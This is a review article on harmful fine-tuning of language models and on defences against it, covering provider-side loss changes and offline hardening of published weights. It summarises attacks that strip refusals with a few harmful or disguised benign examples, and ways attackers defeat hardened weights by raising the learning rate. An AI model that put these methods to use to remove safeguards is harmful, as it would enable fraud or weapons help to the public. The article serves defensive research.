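# Defending open-weight language models against harmful fine-tuning, with and without control of the loss function

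## How fine-tuning removes refusals, and who runs the training

Fine-tuning is a short further round of training that adapts a finished language model to a narrower purpose. Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with fraud or weapons, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Harmful fine-tuning is any further training, deliberate or accidental, after which a model complies with harmful requests it used to refuse. The possible defenses depend largely on who runs the further training. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer can change how the training works, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, cannot control how other people train it.

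### What a training step does

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A model refuses a harmful question through the same process, by giving high probability to the tokens of a reply such as "I can't help with that". Much of the difference between refusing and complying lies in the first few tokens of the answer.

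Training changes these probabilities by way of a loss function: the number that training tries to make small, and which therefore decides the direction of every weight update. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that really does come next in the training example. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the loss there is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6. The losses over an answer add up, and in Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, the documentation of a commercial training service, each token also carries a weight of 0 or 1, so that training can count the assistant's answer and ignore the user's question. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the whole procedure as a search for the weight change Δθ that minimises

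Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the weights of the safety-trained model, sᵢ is the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ is the user's message, and aᵢ is the target answer.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, the software computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a short way in the opposite direction, to θ − α∇L(θ), where the learning rate α controls the step size. A step normally uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. Many people who fine-tune keep the original weights fixed and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method that trains pairs of small matrices and adds their product to the large ones. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, a news article about one training service, notes that LoRA also lets a provider run many jobs on a single pool of hardware,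 which lowers the cost further.

Refusal training uses the same method. The developer collects harmful questions, pairs each with a safe answer and lowers the cross-entropy loss on those pairs. Often the developer adds reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model writes answers, a scorer trained on human judgements grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods store refusals in the weights, which any later training step can change. The loss in a customer's run usually contains no term for refusals, so a change that makes them less likely does not raise that loss unless it worsens the prediction of the customer's answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives this explanation for the damage from harmless data: the objective rewards compliance with the task but does not reward preserving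 safety. Harmful examples do more damage because the loss then falls as the model becomes more willing to give harmful answers. *Booster* (Huang, 2025) calls a weight update of this kind a harmful perturbation.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, used 1,000 examples to train Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model with seven billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with some harmful examples mixed into the data. As they raised the share of harmful examples, called the harmful ratio, the model gave more harmful answers and its loss on the original refusal examples rose. Its accuracy on film reviews hardly changed, so task accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In separate runs on purely harmful data, the loss fell both on the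 harmful answers in the training set and on harmful answers the model had never seen. The model had become more likely to answer harmful questions in general.

### Deliberate, hidden and accidental

It has been public knowledge since 2023 that removing refusals takes very little training. Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful questions with harmful answers. They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of replies with the worst possible grade rose from 1.8% before training to 88.8% after. They also trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on ten examples, for a total of five gradient steps, and the same share rose from 0.3% to 50%.

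Those models are obsolete, but the finding has held up on larger and newer ones. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B on 64 harmful examples. The resulting models scored 0.93 and 0.86 on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request. Each score is the best from 30 training configurations, which is fair because an attacker can also try 30.

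Fine-tuning data can remove a model's refusals without looking harmful. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations, free of toxic content, in which the model took on a new identity that put obedience first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them. After training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 0% to 87.3% on the same measure. A customer can also hide a few openly harmful examples among thousands of ordinary ones.

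Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. One epoch on Alpaca, a popular and harmless set of instructions with helpful answers, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and a similar set called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Deliberate attacks raise the rate much more. Not all harmless data has this effect. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training on film reviews alone left the rate almost unchanged. A plausible reason is that Alpaca pairs requests with willing answers, so training on it teaches the model to comply, whereas training on film-review labels does not. But the two experiments also used different models and learning rates, so they do not isolate the effect of the data. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama-2's safety more.

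Huang and colleagues think that harmful fine-tuning through a provider is more often unintended than deliberate. A customer gathers data from real use, some of it is harmful, and the customer cannot filter it. Huang and colleagues also consider a customer who uploads harmful data to get the provider into legal trouble. The tuned model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider could hardly deny having delivered the answers.

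### The provider and the publisher

In the first of two situations, a provider fine-tunes a model on customers' data. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* shows what a customer typically controls. The customer uploads a file of examples and may set the number of epochs, the size of the LoRA adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate, but not the loss function. Google controls the loss function, and can also inspect the data and test the tuned model.

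OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6, 2027 active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. For example, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several of Amazon's Nova models that customers can fine-tune.

In the second situation, a developer publishes the weights, and anyone can then download them and choose the data, the loss, the learning rate and the length of training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an imbalance in which the defender acts once, before release, and the attacker controls every update after that, including how many there are.

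One model can be in both situations. In *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026), AWS announced fine-tuning on Amazon's servers for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and for Qwen models, whose weights are public. Amazon can defend the copies it trains but has no influence over copies on other people's machines.

A company can own the hardware used for fine-tuning without controlling the loss function. With Thinking Machines' Tinker, the company runs the processors, while the customer writes the training loop and the loss function and can download the trained weights at the end. According to Thinking Machines, a customer's own loss function does not reach its servers, because the software splits the computation so that the servers handle only an equivalent weighted cross-entropy loss. A company in this position could still inspect the training data, but it is hardly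 better able to add a safety term to the loss than a developer who has published the weights.

The useful distinction between defences is therefore whether the defender controls the loss function. In an online defence, the defender controls the training run, including its loss function, and applies the defence during fine-tuning. In an offline defence, the defender builds protection into the weights before release and has no control over later training.

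Most of the technical literature sorts defences by when they act. *Surgery* (2026) and *Antibody* (2026), which each propose a defence, use much the same stages as Huang and colleagues' survey. The stages fit the division into online and offline as follows.

| Stage | What the defender does | Who is in a position to do it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Filters harmful text out of the corpus from which the model first learns | The original developer | Offline |
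| Alignment | Changes the safety training so that refusals better survive later fine-tuning | A developer before release, or a provider before it takes customers' data | Offline |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the loss, the data or the set of weights that may move | Whoever runs the fine-tuning | Online |
| Post-tuning | Repairs the tuned model before it goes into use | Whoever holds the tuned model and wants it safe | Needs the provider's position |

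Repair after training, in the last row, is not strictly an online defence, because it leaves the loss function unchanged. But Hossain and colleagues point out that fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning defences both presuppose central control over the fine-tuning, and an attacker who has just removed a model's refusals has no reason to run a program that restores them. Alignment-stage defences work with or without that control. They also require less computation from a provider because, as *Antibody* notes, they are applied once rather than for every job. Providers could instead repeat the full safety training after each job, but Huang and colleagues report that they do not usually consider this, because of the computation required and because it may make the model worse at the customer's task.

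Some methods act at more than one stage. *Antibody* hardens the model before fine-tuning, then changes how much each example counts during the customer's run. Zloczower and colleagues count only the hardening as a defence for open weights, because the reweighting needs a provider to carry it out.

### When an attack succeeds

An attacker wants a model that is willing to help with harmful requests and still able to do so. Zloczower and colleagues describe this goal using two losses. Harmful loss is the model's average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfil them, and capability loss is its average prediction loss on ordinary tasks. A successful attack leaves both low. A defender can therefore succeed either by keeping harmful loss high or by making capability loss rise as the attack proceeds, so a fall in harmful loss alone does not show that the attacker has gained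 anything useful.

Both losses are averages over fixed reference answers. To find out what a tuned model would write, researchers let it answer prompts and grade its replies. The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers after an attack. Papers differ on what counts as an answer. Qi and colleagues count only replies that get the worst grade from their judge, while Huang and colleagues count every output that a moderation model classifies as harmful, so their percentages are not comparable.

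A cruder method counts every reply that is not a refusal, and it misleads badly. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its refusals without any training. One earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 merely from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the model did reply, but the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their remedy was a set of 313 harmful prompts and a scoring formula:

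score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A judge model labels each answer as a refusal or not and grades how specific and how convincing it is on five-point scales, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of its two rescaled grades. Fluent nonsense also scores 0, while an answer with 0.75 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.875. On 1,361 answers that human labellers had also rated, the formula's scores were on average 0.012 above the human scores, compared with 0.484 above for a search for refusal phrases.

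StrongREJECT has limits. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so a high score shows that the model no longer refuses and answers competently, but it does not measure expert-level danger. Scores also depend on the judge. Souly and colleagues offer two, a large model that follows written instructions and a small model trained to imitate its scores. When Hossain and colleagues used both on attacked copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 0.85 and 0.76. Because the score combines willingness with skill, a weak model can also look safer than it is.

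The most common capability test in this field is MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions across 14 subjects. Other tests cover instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming. Hossain and colleagues mostly use MMLU-Pro alone because, when scores on it fell by 10% or more after an attack, scores on each of four other tests fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. They count an attack only if it lowers the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. Without that condition, a search for the most harmful model can select a badly damaged one. In one such search, the attack on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, when guessing would give about 10%. Its StrongREJECT score was high, but a model in that state offers little practical help to someone planning a crime.

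A provider's defence must also let the model learn the customer's task, since that is what customers pay for. Huang and colleagues therefore measure fine-tune accuracy, the tuned model's accuracy on the customer's kind of question, and require it to be about the same with the defence as without it. A publisher of weights does not face this requirement in the same form.

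## What control of the loss function changes

When a provider fine-tunes a model for a customer, the basic run minimises L_task, the prediction loss on the customer's examples. The provider can add a safety loss, L_safe, which stays low as long as the model refuses harmful requests, and multiply it by a number λ that sets how much it counts. Each training step then has the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α(∇L_task(θₜ) + λ∇L_safe(θₜ))

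where θₜ is the weights after t steps and α is the learning rate. The customer's data determines the first gradient and the provider determines the second. If one step makes refusals less likely, L_safe goes up, and its gradient adds a correction to the next step. The corrections continue for as long as the training does.

A developer who publishes weights chooses θ₀, the starting point, and nothing else. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, define the publisher's problem in these terms: the defender may intervene at step 0 only, and wants harmful training to need as many later steps as possible. Someone else then chooses the data, the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate and the number of steps. Let a stand for one full set of those choices, and a(θ₀) for the weights that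 result. The publisher needs a starting point for which

harm(a(θ₀)) ≤ φ for every a that an attacker can afford

Here harm is some measure of how harmful the model's answers are, and φ is the most harm the publisher will accept. So a provider needs one training rule that works for whatever data customers send, while a publisher needs one set of weights that keeps harm within φ under every training rule. Zloczower and colleagues point out that a publisher also can't counter longer attacks by spending longer on the defence, because the attacker chooses the length of the attack after the defence is finished.

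### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight w is enough to show what control of the loss function changes. Let the harmful loss be ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and the refusal loss be ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Safety training has left the model at w = −1, and we count the model as harmful once w exceeds 0.5.

An attacker who trains on harmful data alone follows the gradient w − 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step shortens the distance to w = 1 by 10%. The distance starts at 2 and has to fall below 0.5, which takes 14 steps.

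Suppose a provider trains on the same harmful data but adds the refusal loss with a weight of 3. The gradient becomes (w − 1) + 3(w + 1), or 4w + 2, which is zero at w = −0.5. Training moves w from −1 to −0.8, then to −0.68 and −0.61, and after ten steps w is within 0.01 of −0.5. At −0.5, the harmful loss contributes −1.5 to the gradient and the refusal loss contributes 3 × 0.5, so they cancel and further training does not move w. Any learning rate below 0.5 leads to the same value, though the rate affects how quickly w reaches it. Above 0.5, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

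The refusal term can be overcome. With a refusal weight of λ, training settles at w = (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), so a weight of 1 gives w = 0 and a weight of 9 gives w = −0.8. If the customer's data made the harmful gradient nine times as strong, a refusal weight of 3 would let w rise to 0.5, the edge of the harmful range. The term also works only while it is in the loss. Anyone who took the model away at w = −0.5 and trained it on the harmful loss alone would push w past 0.5 in 11 steps.

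A publisher can choose only where w starts. Moving the start from −1 to −10 raises the number of steps the attacker needs from 14 to 30. Moving it to −1,000 raises the number only to 73, because each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. The model would also no longer be good at refusing from these starting points, since the refusal loss at −10 is 40.5.

The publisher might instead reshape the harmful loss around the starting point. If the loss is a tenth as steep, the attacker needs 138 steps at the same learning rate. But if the attacker raises the learning rate from 0.1 to 1, the count returns to 14. Steepness and learning rate affect the count only through their product, and changing the learning rate takes no extra compute.

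Real models show a similar dependence on the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained several protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on hazardous biology and measured their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. One of the protections was TAR, which hardens weights by training them against simulated attacks. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the TAR model's accuracy rose only from 0.290 to 0.307 after 510 steps. At 10⁻⁵, it reached 0.638 in about 66 steps. Testing only at the lower rate would have made TAR seem far more effective than it was.

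### What the example leaves out

A real model has billions of weights, and its loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. A publisher can use a steep direction to limit the attacker's learning rate, which an example with one weight cannot show. Suppose a second weight, v, adds 50v² to the harmful loss. The curvature, or the rate at which the gradient changes, is then 100 along v, compared with 1 along w. Any learning rate above 0.02 makes v overshoot by more at every step. An attacker who uses 0.01 to be safe needs 138 steps to bring w past 0.5. If the publisher also makes the loss a tenth as steep along w, the attacker needs 1,386 steps, and a higher learning rate can at best halve that.

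The two-weight version also helps reconcile papers that seem to disagree. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss can work on its own, because a flat loss permits larger learning rates, so they prefer to increase the curvature. Earlier work had tried to do this by maximising the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) show that the harmful loss can still fall quickly despite a high condition number if its gradient is large near the released weights. They therefore aim for both a high condition number and a plateau. Both positions fit the example, because flatness along w does little to help the publisher until steepness along v limits the learning rate.

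The attacker can also change the optimiser. With only v and w, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight would recover most of the lost speed. In large models, the steep directions do not line up with single weights, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that optimisers that estimate curvature are too inexact to escape the slowdown entirely. They also prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of such defences. Either way, the publisher gains only delay, because w can still pass 0.5 eventually in the two-weight version.

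They also consider two other ways to slow an attacker. One is to place the model in a bad local minimum, which small training steps cannot escape. Such minima seem to be rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and adding random noise to the training steps can get a model out of them. The other is to start the model far from a good solution to the harmful task, as with the start at −10. A language model has less of this protection than the example, because pretraining has already brought its weights close to good solutions for most tasks, including harmful ones.

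In one respect, the example makes the provider's task look too easy. Its single refusal loss covers all harmful behaviour, so w cannot move towards harm without raising it. A real provider's safety loss covers a limited set of prompts, and a model can keep refusing those while it starts to comply with others. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this situation mathematically for two online strategies: limiting the safety loss on a stand-in safety dataset, and keeping the weights close to those of the original model. The result of limiting the safety loss depends on how closely the stand-in data resembles the original safety training data and how much it overlaps with the customer's data. The result of limiting weight movement depends on how sensitive the model's safety is to small changes around its starting weights.

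The example has no capability loss either, so it cannot represent a defence that lets w reach 1 but leaves the attacker with a useless model. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked six offline defences on four models for three epochs, all 72 defended runs left the model more harmful than at release, as the example would predict. In some of those runs, however, the model also lost general ability.

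### What an offline defence has to achieve

If publishers can usually do no more than delay harmful fine-tuning, a defence needs a standard that specifies how much delay, against whom, and with how much harm to other users. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed one that much of the later work on offline defences uses or adapts. Under this standard, a model is immunised if it meets conditions of resistance, stability and generalisation, while trainability is optional.

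To define resistance to the attack, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness and a threshold φ. Strong resistance means the model stays at or below φ however many training steps the attacker takes. Weak resistance means it stays there for a limited number of steps, which the defender tries to make exceed the attacker's budget. In the one-weight example, no starting point gives strong resistance, but starting at −10 gives weak resistance for 29 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

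How much protection a successful defence provides depends heavily on the harmfulness threshold φ. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends setting φ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. Under a looser threshold, the defended model only has to be less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper accepts this as a research goal for difficult datasets but does not consider it a defence. That seems right, since a model could meet the looser threshold and still answer most harmful requests.

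Stability means that the immunised model performs about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. Without this condition, a publisher could achieve resistance by ruining the model. Stability also means that a defence should not make the model easier to jailbreak.

The defender will not have the attacker's data, so a defence built with one set of harmful examples should generalise to others. This is easier when both sets come from the same domain, such as toxic text, than when a defence built with toxic text has to withstand an attack that uses harmful questions and answers. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues leave open how much generalisation a publisher can realistically expect.

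Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about as many steps as before. It is optional because a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But people fine-tune open models for many ordinary reasons, and if a defence blocks them, many will want to remove it and will share ways to do so.

The definitions cover only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. They also exclude any attacker who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch, a threat the paper leaves to controls on computing hardware.

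Weak resistance depends on the attacker's budget, and researchers have disagreed about what budget to assume. Rosati's group tested an early defence against one epoch on 10,000 harmful examples. A critic objected that this was tiny compared with the cost of pretraining. The critic argued that people who simply wanted an unrestricted open model might spend a million dollars or more, and that a state or a large terrorist group might spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch. The critic saw no promising way to hold off a state or group with that budget. Rosati's group conceded that the tested attacks were very small and that no defence of this type would hinder an organisation able to train its own model. They maintained that raising the cost for everyone else was still worthwhile, especially if oversight of computing hardware could one day detect large training runs.

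The critic has the stronger case on current evidence. A defence that made Qi and colleagues' 20-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo a thousand times as expensive would raise its price to $200, which would deter very few people beyond the merely curious. The defence would do more to prevent accidents, because someone fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose will not search for settings that defeat it.

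### Grades of access

Fine-tuning services differ in what they let customers set, so few models fit neatly into "closed" or "open" when it comes to fine-tuning. Provider documentation online in late 2026 shows three levels of access.

| | Provider sets the loss | Customer supplies the loss | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | OpenAI, Microsoft | Thinking Machines, Fireworks | Any downloadable model |
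| Training data | Customer; provider can inspect it | Customer; host can inspect it | Anyone, unseen |
| Loss function | Provider | Customer | Anyone |
| Learning rate and length of training | Customer, within the provider's limits | Customer | Anyone |
| Hardware | Provider's | Host's | Anyone's |
| Can the defender keep a refusal term in the loss? | Yes | Not reliably | No |

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* notes that when the weights are public, an attacker can change the model's architecture and the way it generates text, as well as the training settings. For example, a defence that depends on a particular layer works only if the attacker leaves that layer alone.

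Tinker belongs to the middle grade. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains why Tinker's split computation gives customers full control of the loss. The server returns the log-probability of each target token, and the customer's computer calculates how much the loss would change with a slight change in each one. The server then uses these rates of change as the token weights. By the chain rule, the resulting gradient is exactly the gradient of the customer's loss. This method needs about one and a half times the computation of a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

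Fireworks describes the same arrangement on its *Loss Functions* page and accepts any differentiable loss written in Python. Its customers also set the learning rate and the other optimiser settings. Even common training safeguards are optional on these services. For example, many reinforcement learning methods keep the model close to its earlier behaviour by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another. Thinking Machines leaves that penalty out of its built-in losses and lets customers add it to the reward.

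A host of this kind updates the weights on its own servers, so it could in principle add a refusal gradient before the update. It would then no longer deliver the exact gradient it advertises. The defence would also be weak, because a customer who controls the rest of the loss can include a term of the opposite sign. In the one-weight example, adding three times the refusal loss has no effect if the customer subtracts the same amount.

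When the provider sets the loss, customers have only a few options. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* takes a model, a file of training data and one of three methods: supervised, reinforcement or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. For supervised jobs, OpenAI's *Methods* lists the batch size, the number of epochs and a multiplier on the learning rate. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* has the same three settings and a choice of method. None of these would remove a refusal term the provider had added. In the example, they would change how quickly w approaches −0.5, and the provider can rule out learning rates high enough to make the run unstable.

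OpenAI's other two methods give customers more influence. In a DPO job, the customer can lower a setting called beta to weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. In a reinforcement job, the customer supplies the grader, which can be a Python program or another model with the customer's instructions, and its scores determine which answers become more likely. OpenAI still runs the training and could add a safety term, but the customer has written much of the objective that the term would have to outweigh.

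OpenAI is restricting this kind of access. In July 2026 it stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027.

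## Adding refusals to the training loss

The most direct online defence builds the safety loss from refusals. The provider keeps its own set of harmful prompts, pairs each prompt x with a refusal r, and adds λ times this loss to the task loss:

L_safe(θ) = the average of −log p(r | x ; θ)

This refusal-likelihood loss is small when the model is likely to refuse, at 0.11 for a refusal probability of 0.9. It rises to 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

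The force on the weights grows too, but it levels off. A model computes token probabilities from raw scores, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. The size is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it never exceeds 1. As in the example with one weight, enough harmful data can still outweigh the term at any fixed λ.

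### Refusals as extra training data

A provider can get the same effect without editing the loss function, by mixing refusals into the customer's dataset. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes this kind of training as a single cross-entropy loss over the combined data. With N customer examples and M refusals, the average loss per example is

(N × L_task + M × L_safe) / (N + M)

which is L_task + (M/N) × L_safe multiplied by a constant. One refusal per hundred customer examples therefore sets λ to 0.01, and doubling the number of refusals doubles λ. If the software averages over tokens instead of examples, short refusals count for less than this ratio suggests.

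The paper also cites an earlier finding that mixing about 5% refusals into ordinary training data is often enough to make a model respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. When the training data is harmful, the effect depends on the ratio of refusals to harmful examples.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Each run used 1,000 customer examples, mostly film reviews to classify, plus 100 refusals. Adding the refusals lowered the attack success rate from 34.9% to 3.1% when 50 of the customer's examples were harmful, but only from 53.8% to 37.5% when 250 were. The refusals outnumbered the harmful examples in the first case but not in the second, and a provider that doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful can't tell which case it is in.

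(The attack success rates in this section are shares of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful, and they are comparable only within a paper.)

### Choosing the refusals

Adding safety data can also make a model less safe. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on seven harmless tasks, including mathematics, coding and translation. Without safety data, the average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 20.2%. When they added one safety example per hundred task examples, the effect depended on the source. Random examples from Aegis, an open safety dataset, lowered the rate to 7.5%, but random examples from BeaverTails, a larger collection of harmful questions with human-labelled answers, raised it to 59.2%.

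Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. In support of this, the rate fell to 27.9% when one of their comparison methods kept only refusals of harmful requests and then balanced them across types of harm, though this was still worse than adding nothing. Their own method, DataRx, lowered the rate to 13.7% by also taking the model's existing behavior into account. For each harmful prompt, it compares the model's internal activations on the reference refusal with those on the model's own answer, and it selects the prompts where the two differ most.

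This should help because a prompt that the model already refuses has a loss and gradient near zero, so training on it does very little. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues paired every prompt with the same one-line refusal and compared training on prompts the model had answered with training on prompts it had refused. The answered prompts gave better protection on all three models they tested.

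Even well-chosen refusals protected some tasks much better than others. With chosen Aegis examples, Llama's attack success rate was below 1.3% after fine-tuning on five of the seven tasks, but 10.6% after translation and 15.0% after coding. Adding more Aegis examples sometimes raised the rate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the examples' limited coverage, which may cause the model to overfit to the kinds of risk they include. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) reports a similar problem with its method, which sets a minimum refusal likelihood for each example. These limits did not generalise when they were built from one dataset of safety examples, so the researchers switched to the 330,000 question-and-answer pairs of the full BeaverTails.

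### Alternating between safety and the task

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the two losses into separate phases, alternating between training on safety examples and training on the customer's data. Short safety phases worked badly, although a provider would prefer them because safety steps use computation without helping the customer's task. With Llama-2-7B and film-review data that was 10% harmful, the attack success rate was 46.0% for cycles of 500 safety steps and 500 task steps, and 48.4% for cycles of 100 and 900. With no safety steps, it was 51.6%.

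Huang and colleagues found that the weights were drifting a long way during each phase, and suspected that this was the cause. Lisa therefore adds a pull towards the weights at the end of the previous phase. One cycle is

- safety phase: starting from θₜ, take 100 steps to lower L_safe(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θₜ‖², and call the result θ̃
- task phase: starting from θ̃, take 900 steps to lower L_task(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ̃‖², which gives θₜ₊₁

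The pull adds ρ(θ − θ̃) to the gradient in the task phase, so it strengthens in proportion to the distance travelled.

On 5,000 film-review examples, Lisa's attack success rate rose from 36.6% to 43.6% as the harmful ratio increased from 5% to 30%, compared with 49.1% to 53.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 42.0% to 49.3% for a method that mixed in safety data. These rates look high partly because the starting model was not very safe, since its rate was already 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on clean film reviews. Lisa's accuracy on the reviews averaged 94.8%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. On grade-school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), Lisa lowered Llama-2-7B's attack success rate from 52.3% to 36.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 22.1% to 17.9%. On Mistral-7B, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%.

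The pull seems to provide most of the protection. Averaged over the harmful ratios, alternation alone lowered the attack success rate only from 48.3% to 46.1%, while the pull alone, with no safety data, lowered it to 32.5%. The pull alone also reduced accuracy to 87.0%, because it held the model close to a starting point that could not do the task. With both, the attack success rate was 39.6% and accuracy was nearly normal.

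Lisa is therefore sensitive to ρ. With ρ at 0.01, the pull had no visible benefit, and the attack success rate was 50.0%. The rate fell to 40.9% at the default of 1 and to 36.3% at 10, where accuracy was about one point lower than with no pull. The proof that Lisa converges also requires ρ to exceed a bound on the curvature of the losses, which a provider will not usually know.

### Removing the conflict between gradients

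To find out why these defences weaken as the harmful ratio rises, Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the task gradient and the safety gradient. It is positive when the two point in broadly the same direction and negative when they conflict. The similarity was 0.02 with clean customer data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was.

Their method, SafeGrad, removes the conflicting part of the task gradient before each update. Let g be the task gradient and s the safety gradient. If their dot product g·s is negative, SafeGrad replaces g with

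g′ = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²) s

and otherwise it leaves g alone. The weights then move by −α(g′ + λs).

Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (3, −2) and s = (0, 1). With λ = 1, adding the gradients gives (3, −1). Training moves against the gradient, so the second weight goes up and the safety loss rises. SafeGrad first changes g to (3, 0), which makes the sum (3, 1), so the second weight goes down and the safety loss falls. A plain sum would need a λ above 2 to lower the safety loss, and this threshold increases with the amount of harmful data. SafeGrad works with any positive λ. In the earlier example with one weight, SafeGrad would let w rise to −0.8 on the first step, when the refusal gradient is still zero, and then bring it back towards −1.

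This holds only for small steps and for the safety prompts in the current batch. Yi and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the final update may not follow the exact direction that SafeGrad computed.

SafeGrad also changes the safety loss. On the safety prompts, it lowers the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the model in training, instead of raising the probability of one written refusal. Each prompt then provides information about every possible next token, which means that training needs far fewer prompts. With ten safety examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with cross-entropy on refusals.

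When Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned on film reviews, SafeGrad kept the attack success rate between 3.3% and 4.4% at every harmful ratio from 5% to 25%. Average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The results were similar on news classification and mathematics, and on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack success rate averaged 2.9% and 5.8%. The penalty weight λ had little effect. When Yi and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 100, the attack success rate fell from 4.4% to a low of 3.4%, and accuracy dropped by about one point.

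Those figures may overstate how well SafeGrad works. Its safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from versions of BeaverTails, so the safety prompts matched the attack unusually well. *Antibody* reports that in a widely used version, which Yi and colleagues appear to have used, the safety training, attack and test examples overlap.

### Giving suspect examples less weight

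Antibody uses the probability of a refusal to set how much the model learns from each example in the customer's run, but the run itself doesn't need to include refusals. This works only if the model keeps recognising harmful requests throughout the run, so the provider first prepares it in a separate stage.

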